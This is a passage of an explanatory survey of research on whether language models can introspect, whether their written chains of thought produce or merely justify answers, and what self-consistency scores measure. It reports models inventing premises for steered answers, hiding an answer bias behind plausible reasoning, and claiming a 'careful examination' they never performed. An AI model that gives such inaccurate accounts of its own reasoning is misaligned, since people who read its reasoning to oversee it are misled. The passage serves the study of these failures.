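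In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Detection also depended heavily on the warning about injected thoughts. When the user left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models.

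| | Reported an injection, best layer | Named the right concept, best layer | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

When these models guessed wrong, they mostly named common, concrete things rather than words close to the right one. If they had some access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been close, such as "toast" for "bread". For Qwen, "apple" seems to be a disposition much like the number 7. When Lederman and Mahowald simply told it to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%, although other wordings of the request lowered this sharply.

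The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while the right ones came later, after about 43 words for one of the layers tested. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. They conclude that the model first registers an anomaly and then guesses. If the injection continues during the reply, it can eventually push the model towards the right word.

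Some of Qwen's apparent detections may reflect a general readiness to say yes, since it was also more willing to agree to absurd claims during injections. In one of the settings where its reports of injection looked most credible, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injection more often than that, so readiness to say yes doesn't fully explain the reports in that setting. But in some other layers, Qwen said that a different model had received an injection as often as it said so of itself.

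Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an injection from a strange prompt. They either injected a concept into the model's activations or told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in both cases. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. A general ability to detect that something is unusual would explain these results.

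*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found an even simpler explanation for the yes/no answers in its own experiments: the injection causes a general shift in the model's output probabilities. But the same study found that Llama 3.1 8B could identify which of ten sentences had received the injection far more often than chance, provided the injection was in an early layer. A general shift towards yes can't explain that result.

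Work on the network's internals also supports a separation between noticing an injected concept and naming it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma3-27B to a two-step process. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that make the model answer "no" by default. Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. The ability to detect injections appeared only after further training, as the base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

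This criticism applies less to the forced-word experiment. Injecting "bread" made the model accept "bread" more than an unrelated injection did, and a mere sense that something was unusual can't explain this difference. The model also only had to match the word in the reply to its earlier state, which could be much easier than naming the concept.

### How much of the content survives

If an earlier state can influence a later answer, researchers should be able to measure how much of its content gets through. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured this in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. The model's first reply was fixed in advance, so it contained no clue to the concept. Any effect on the later answer had to pass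 through the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens.

When the model was asked plainly whether it detected an injected thought, the probability that it answered "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model might gain access to its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without.

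To measure the content, they injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it from a numbered list. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to say "death" after an injection of "death" wouldn't be enough. The model had to give the number that stood next to the word. They then calculated the mutual information, which is how much the guess reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

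I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

X is the injected concept, Y is the model's guess, and H is again entropy, now measured in bits (base-2 logarithms). With nine equally likely concepts, H(X) is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so a perfect guesser would score 3.17 and a random one 0. A score can also be expressed as the number of equally likely concepts that would have the same entropy.

| Prompt | Information recovered | Concepts still in play |
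|---|---|---|
| None recovered | 0 bits | 9 |
| Plain question | 0.61 bits | 5.9 |
| With the document on introspection | 1.05 bits | 4.3 |
| Best of 24 prompts | 1.66 bits | 2.8 |

The researchers read the guesses from layers near the end of the network but before the last two or three, where the signal weakens. The results varied greatly between concepts. With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

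This partly answers the claim that models register only an anomaly, since an anomaly without content couldn't narrow nine concepts down to about three. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and report that the most information about the concept came through with prompts where the model did no better than chance at saying whether there had been an injection.

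Whether a model can hold a choice depends more on whether the choice persists than on whether the model recognizes it. If a player writes "goldfish" on a card and then forgets doing so, the choice is still fixed as long as the player's answers depend on the card. *Latent Introspection* shows that something absent from the text can persist in the stored numbers and influence a later answer, but not that a model puts anything there by itself. Without an injection, the stored numbers can't contain a choice that differs between two identical conversations.

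The effect is also fragile. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document on introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the Qwen model, injections also changed the answers to some unrelated questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On one set of these questions, the probability of "yes" changed by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injected thoughts.

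Other tests of self-knowledge have given conflicting results too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. In another test, models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models. Both tests concern a model's general tendencies, so even a clear success wouldn't show that a model remembers what it intended in a particular conversation.

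### People who defend choices they didn't make

People do have a private memory, but their explanations can still follow the record instead of the original choice. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked for reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later study of moral and political attitudes, people noticed more often, in 33% to 50% of trials.

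Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared pairs of AI replies. After some choices, Wu presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. Participants detected only 9% of 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

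These participants had made a real choice moments earlier, which most models in a guessing game have not, but they still fitted their reasons to what they saw. Some justifications matched the original reply even though the participant hadn't reported a swap, so the first choice could leave a trace that the participant didn't mention.

Wu also ran a version of the experiment on fifteen language models. Each model chose between two replies, and the user then thanked it for preferring the other one. Unlike the human participants, the models could reread their choice. Nine almost always corrected the user, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4.1% to 33% of trials. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, called one reply unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as clear and relevant after the user said the model had chosen it.

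Removing the models' written reasons and leaving only their choices visible made four of them more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six models still corrected the user nearly every time. Wu concludes that some models detect the mistake by matching the user's claim against their earlier wording, while others judge the two replies again. A model that judges again can correct the user without remembering its first decision, as long as its preference hasn't changed.

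When the user described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the typical model changed it in 91.4% of trials. Many of these models had corrected a user who calmly misstated the choice, so they could find their earlier choice in the text but still changed it under pressure.

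## Does a written chain of thought produce the answer or justify it?

Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that the wording of a prompt can bias a model's answer in ways the model's explanation leaves out. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short and found that on some tasks the answer rarely changed (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023).

Later work suggests that a chain of thought can either produce the answer or justify it. On easy questions, researchers can often read a model's answer from its activations before it has written any reasoning. On harder questions, the answer tends to settle partway through the reasoning, and changing the steps before that point often changes the answer.

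In the guessing games, the worry was that no earlier state lay behind a consistent answer. With written reasoning, the worry is that an earlier state fixed the answer and the model wrote its reasoning to fit. Here we want the model to fit its answer to its earlier words, because those words are the working. If a model writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, and then picks 7.2% because it has read that line, the reasoning produced the answer. But the model may already have settled on 7.2% and written the line to fit, and the text could be identical in both cases.

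### Cutting the reasoning short

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after its answer has settled. To look for it, Lanham and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer at each point. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

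In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the chat model's reasoning, and the chat model continued from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the chat model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options. It evidently relied on the written reasoning here, since it did not choose the correct answer, 7.2%, which was also listed and was slightly closer to 6%.

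A chain of thought can evidently change an answer without improving it. On logic questions from China's civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other question set except algebra.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cutting the reasoning short shows what a model would answer if stopped, but not what its internal state contained. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at the state itself. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question:

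- whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima
- whether a statement fits a set of clues about the order of objects (logical deduction)
- whether an action is socially acceptable
- whether a sentence about sport is plausible

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon. For each model and task, they used 500 training questions to build a probe from two averages:

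w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Here μ(yes) is the average activation for questions the model went on to answer yes, and μ(no) is the average for the others. The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between its activations and w.

They measured the probes by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen question from the "yes" group scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the "no" group. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

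| Task | Probe AUC across the five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

All runs of the same question share one state at the colon, so the probe detects a disposition rather than a choice made in a particular run. The disposition is probably also less specific than "my answer is B", because when Cox and colleagues translated the directions into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task.

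They infer that the models work out logical deductions during the reasoning, too late for the probe to detect. The differences between tasks mostly fit this, although reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions, and their answers were still easier to predict.

The differences between models fit less well. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, far more than the others, yet its answers there were the most predictable. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the least predictable. The smaller model may have been close to guessing, since it got only 62% of these questions right. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so many of its answers could have been different in another run, and no probe could have predicted those reliably.

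### A predictable answer can still depend on the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer straight away. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its sports answers, even though the probe had predicted its answers on that task with an AUC of 0.956.

They then had GPT-5 alter the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. Depending on the model, this changed between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms, where the probes had been almost perfect. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, but the effect is large in all five models. So even when probes can easily read a model's early leaning, a contrary argument can still change its answer.

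There are two routes by which such a leaning could affect the answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

P(R | Q) is the chance that the model writes reasoning R when asked question Q, and P(A | Q, R) is the chance that it then gives answer A. A leaning towards one answer can affect P(R | Q), so that the model mostly writes arguments for that answer and then follows them. It can also affect P(A | Q, R), so that the model gives its favoured answer whatever it has written. An early probe might predict the answer equally well in both cases, but the reasoning affects the answer only in the first.

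Wan and colleagues found signs that written reasoning both produces answers and justifies ones the model already favored. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and estimated each model's prior belief from the probabilities it gave the options when it answered without reasoning. In their main example, Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, stronger beliefs went with shorter reasoning, fewer arguments against the other options and more frequent support for the original answer. When the model's prior belief was more confidently wrong, a larger share of its errors came from the reasoning it wrote, and it still mostly gave the answer that reasoning supported. These are correlations, so some property of the questions could cause both the strong beliefs and the one-sided reasoning.

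### Steering a model to the wrong answer

Cox and colleagues used steering to test whether the direction found by the probe affects the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations towards the wrong answer at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the original state, x′ is the steered one and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

A strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model so much that it guesses, and guessing between two answers will change its answer about half the time. So as a control, the researchers pushed by the same amount in a random direction at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than the control for every model and task. The gap was widest in the larger models, mainly because random pushes disrupted them less.

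The models justified their new answers in two main ways. Sometimes they invented a premise, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. One model, steered towards "plausible" on a sentence about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

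Most of the steered reasoning was less tidy than these examples. In a random sample of 200 steered answers, GPT-5-mini judged that 47 had only a false premise, 40 had only a faulty conclusion and 108 had both. It rated the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because every answer in the sample was wrong. Reasoning with both faults became more common as steering grew stronger, so in some of these cases steering had probably damaged the model rather than redirected it.

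The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer. As Cox and colleagues acknowledge, the model could have reasoned well about limes and then answered "implausible" because the steering changed that last word. Their results show that the direction can affect the answer and can be read before the reasoning starts, but they don't show that the state at the colon determines the answer. Researchers could test that by changing the state at the colon without steering the later tokens.

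The same method had little success on the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering hardly beat the control on any task. Cox and colleagues suspect that training a model to reason makes its answers depend more on the written reasoning. The method may also be a poor fit for this model, since steering failed even on anachronisms, where the probes could predict the answer well.

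### Easy questions and hard ones

Larger reasoning models do show early answers, mainly on easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions were multiple-choice and came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, and GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science.

The experiment used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer at many points in each chain of thought. The first was a probe on the activations of all the tokens so far. The second, forced answering, made the model answer immediately. In the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named an answer if the reasoning had indicated one. Simple probes on a single token did no better than chance, perhaps because no single token reliably encodes the answer during long reasoning.

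On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, well before Gemini could tell the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still working the answer out. Their score for this compares how the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy changed as the reasoning went on. A score near 0 means the two rose together.

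| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 was given an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". A probe assigned more than 90% confidence to one option before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's confidence didn't change.

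Another question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The model first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it rose to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the version as relevant, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. If the model had been stopped just before that step, its first answer would have looked settled.

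Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. Steps of this kind made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the rest. The model still wrote them at nearly half the usual rate when its answer never wavered, so the figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that these steps are genuine when they appear. Shifts in the probe's confidence and changes of mind in the text also came in no consistent order.

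Smaller studies have found both early and late answers. *MicroLens* (2026) reads which words a model's internal state favours at each token. In one example, Gemma-3-4B's state already ranked "Canberra" first at the end of the question, before the model had written "Australia" in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can act or abstain. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the decision was no easier to read from activations than from text. The AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. A probe placed that late may only be reading the explanation the model has just written.

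### The sentence that settles it

On problems that need reasoning, one sentence often makes most of the difference. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three reasoning models after each sentence and recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in the answer it gave after sentence i. The gain from each sentence is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

and they call the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This model reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of its reasoning, depending on the set of problems, whereas Gemma 4 26B reached it after only 13% to 23%.

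Before the boundary, models often favored another answer with some confidence and then dropped it. To test whether the earlier text mattered more than the later, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems.

| Numbers changed | Answer kept when the changes came before the boundary | Answer kept when they came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
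| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison slightly favours their conclusion because the model could still read the intact earlier part when they changed the later numbers, whereas they removed everything after the boundary when they changed the earlier ones. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases. The later text could therefore affect the answer, although it usually didn't change it when left unaltered.

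Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' findings, but the two studies may not disagree. Scalena and colleagues left out every problem that a model could solve without reasoning, and we'd expect the earliest answers on those problems.

### Settling on an answer before writing it

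In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far ahead of the visible answer a model's preference settles. They gave Qwen3-4B short arithmetic problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to state its answer only on the last line.

To find when the model's preference settled, the researchers calculated the log-odds of yes against no at each token, as if the verdict came next. They counted the preference as settled at the first token where the log-odds favoured the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and kept favouring it afterwards. Forking the response wouldn't have found this point, because the model ran at temperature 0 and every copy would have reached the same verdict.

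On the even-or-odd problems, the answer became visible after 41 to 54 tokens, and the preference settled about 17 to 20 tokens before that. The model may already have written most of its working by then, so the gap could just be the tokens it needed to get from the result to the verdict line.

A comparison task is harder to explain this way. The model had to say whether a + b is greater than c + d, and its preference settled after about five tokens on average. It got 10 of the 64 problems wrong, and in eight of those it had settled on the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens in advance. In a stricter repetition of the study, the lead was shorter but still positive.

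Zhang and colleagues avoid calling this preference a belief. The preference depends on the exact wording of the possible verdicts, and they can identify when it settles only by looking back from the end. When they steered the activations, the preference shifted a little, but the final answers didn't reliably change.

### The answer or just the next word?

A probe that decodes an answer partway through the reasoning may be detecting only the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes on Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted which candidate the model was about to name and was right 96.6% of the time. The other predicted the final answer and was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance.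 The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 39% four tokens before to 86% one token before.

The same team found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions. A probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the model would name, and could often read that answer before the model had mentioned any option. When the model answered wrongly, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't say which difference reversed the result.

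This problem matters more for readings taken in the middle of a text that discusses several options than for Cox and colleagues' probes, because at the colon the model isn't about to name an answer.

### The car wash question

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 responses to varied prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. At least 85% of the sampled responses to each prompt were wrong.

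Longer reasoning hardly reduced the errors. Most of the initial improvement disappeared with a higher length limit, because the original limit had cut off many responses before they reached an answer. One response covered walking speed, the weather and effort, and briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, but left that unresolved.

Jo also tried to read the early answer with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For activations from just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% on unrelated text.

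The oracle also read "walk" in five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving. It can't have been picking up the upcoming words in those five, because the model was about to write "drive". Jo suggests that the model defaults to walking and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default at the last moment. But the oracle may have picked up something about the question, such as the short distance, rather than an answer the model had settled on. Its "walk" readings were at least as common before "drive" as before "walk", so we can't use them to determine what the model had decided in a given response.

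The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. Even with the recommendation in view, it recognised "walk" in only 2 of 16 responses when Jo asked what answer the model would give, but in 11 when Jo asked whether the model would say walk or drive. The behavioural result is much stronger than the evidence from activations, and shows that a model can have a stable disposition towards a wrong answer and write sensible-looking reasons for it nearly every time.

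### An early answer can have honest reasons

Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. Someone who sees at a glance that 3,735 is divisible by 5 may explain afterwards that it ends in 5. The explanation comes after the answer but gives the real reason for it. A model's early state could likewise reflect the facts that the model later writes down.

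Reasoning can also be sound without being faithful. A student who has looked up an answer can write a correct proof of it, even though the proof isn't how they reached the answer. If we only want to know whether the answer is right, checking the proof is enough. But whether the reasoning produced the answer matters when we use it to learn why a model acted as it did, or to predict what it will do in another case.

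The text written after an answer settles may have other uses. It gives the model a chance to find a mistake, as in the Python example, and Scalena and colleagues note that it might help with later turns of the conversation. So early settling alone doesn't show that the reasoning is false. To show that, we need evidence that something the model left out helped determine its answer.

### One answer to two opposite questions

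Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for such evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, revised from a 2025 paper) by reversing ordinary questions. They used 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", about properties such as films' release dates and places' locations. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. The researchers asked each model every question ten times, each time in a separate conversation, and told it to reason step by step.

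They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean.

Suppose a model answers yes to 56% of questions about whether one film came out later than another, when yes is correct for half of them. For one pair of films, it is right nine times out of ten when the answer is yes but only three times out of ten when the answer is no. This pair would count as unfaithful. The model seems to favour yes for this type of question, and none of its chains of thought mentions that.

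| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs. It may be low partly because this version often declined to answer. For 27% of the questions, at least one of its ten responses was inconclusive. When the researchers raised its thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5% and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. In some cases, the model used the extra tokens to invent reasons for an answer.

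For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In the response that Arcuschin and colleagues show, the reasoning correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model answered no in 126 of 200 responses, although the correct answer is yes. The reasoning this time was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

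Each argument reads reasonably well alone. We can see the fault only by comparing the two conversations, because the model applied a standard in one and dropped it in the other. Asking both questions in the same conversation could have missed the bias, because the model could have read its first answer and then given the opposite answer to the second question to stay consistent.

### Did the model recall different facts?

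These results could also arise if the order of the names in a question affects which facts the model recalls, and the model then derives its answer from those facts. If it recalls 1994 as a film's release year in one conversation and 1996 in another, it can contradict itself without having leaned towards either answer beforehand.

Arcuschin and colleagues reply that this can't explain some pairs, because the model cited the same facts in both conversations and changed only its argument. But these made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs across eight models. In a median of 52%, the model changed the facts it cited but kept the same style of argument. The researchers still suspect motivated selection in those pairs, because the models tended to cite the correct value for one question and a wrong value for the reversed question.

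That pattern is weak evidence, though, because the criteria for selecting pairs help to create it. A pair counts only if the model does much better on one question than on the other. If the model states different facts for the two questions, the accuracy of those facts will usually match the accuracy of its answers, whatever caused the difference.

Their better evidence comes from probes, which showed that activations partly encode the bias before the reasoning begins. This fits an early leaning towards yes or no, but such a leaning could also influence which facts the model recalls. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the model would derive its answer from the facts it had written, and the early leaning would have helped to select those facts.

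Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. Questions that use "south of" are arguably ambiguous, since people seldom use the phrase for places on different continents. In earlier versions of the study, the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell as the researchers removed ambiguous questions. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining data are still ambiguous. That remaining ambiguity can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 13% rate, but it makes the rates below 2% hard to interpret.

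### A correct answer with a missing proof

Arcuschin and colleagues also found reasoning that fails to support a correct answer. They tested six models on problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of values for n = 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n, although its text contains no such examination.

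In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid, so it could recognise the gap at least when asked to check. Memorisation might explain some of these shortcuts, because a model that saw the answer in training can reach it without a proof. But the researchers found similar shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. The shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. When a model retried a problem where it had taken a shortcut, it took one again in 65% of new attempts, compared with 18.8% across all problems.

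## What do self-consistency scores measure?

Self-consistency scores mostly measure how a model is disposed to answer. Researchers ask a model the same question many times, or ask it several related questions, and score how well the answers agree. When the model can't see its other answers, their agreement must come from the weights and the prompt, which the runs share. But a model can repeat a false answer as reliably as a true one, and what it repeats may depend more on the order or wording of the options than on their content.

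The main evaluations differ in what the model can see when it answers.

| Evaluation | What the model sees | Where agreement can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The same prompt each time | A disposition, true or false, or something in the prompt |
| Related questions asked separately | One question at a time | Dispositions that fit together, or the same empty answer to everything |
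| Related questions answered in one reply | Its own earlier answers | All of the above, or fitting to the transcript |
| Contrast-consistent search | A question with an answer already attached | Any yes/no feature of the question |
| Preference tests | One choice or valuation at a time | A disposition about the options, their order or the format |

### Ten answers to one question

The simplest method draws several answers to one prompt at a temperature above 0. Majority voting, which the literature often calls self-consistency, returns the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT uses the same kind of samples to look for hallucinations. According to *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), SelfCheckGPT measures how closely several responses from one model agree in meaning.

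Semantic entropy turns the disagreement into a number. A language model sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "1931" and "It opened in 1931" count as the same. *HalluScan* (2026) defines it as ordinary entropy, computed over groups of answers instead of tokens:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, with the sum running over all groups k.

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose we ask a model ten times when a certain bridge opened. Six answers give 1931, three give 1930 and one gives 1929. The majority vote is 1931, and the semantic entropy is

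−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

Ten different years would give a semantic entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. Ten identical answers would give 0, whether or not the bridge opened in that year. Semantic entropy works best on answers that a model makes up when it doesn't know, because these tend to vary from sample to sample. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes such answers as only a subset of hallucinations. A model that learned a false date in training may give it every time.

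As the number of samples grows, a majority vote settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 50 samples will almost never be right.

### Wrong every time

This happens often on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The table shows the results on GPQA-Diamond when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning.

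| Model | Majority answer correct | At least 80% of samples agree | Wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than the mid-sized one. Agreement still partly predicted correctness. Across Ding's twelve comparisons, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without making more errors.

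These models are from 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models. On 88% of the 48 questions, at least 80% of Claude Opus 4.7's samples gave the same answer, and 36% of those shared answers were wrong. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of the questions where its samples agreed this often. Some of these answers may have been wrongly marked as errors, because a minority of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

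Ding also shuffled the answer options. With GPT-4.1, the majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions, and with GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. So a model can pick option C in nearly all of 50 samples without a stable view of what option C says. Its tendency to pick C is also a disposition, but it is weak evidence of what the model believes about the subject of the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffling to separate errors that persist from errors that depend on the prompt.

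A more accurate model can have more of these repeated errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three models questions about financial documents and resampled each answer eight times. Qwen3-8B was the most accurate of the three, but 19% of its answers were wrong and unanimous, nearly two thirds of its errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the least accurate, the figure was 5%, about an eighth of its errors. A detector that looks for disagreement could therefore catch most of Llama's errors but would miss most of Qwen's.

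Larger models don't seem less prone to repeating the same error across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in the larger models, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common.

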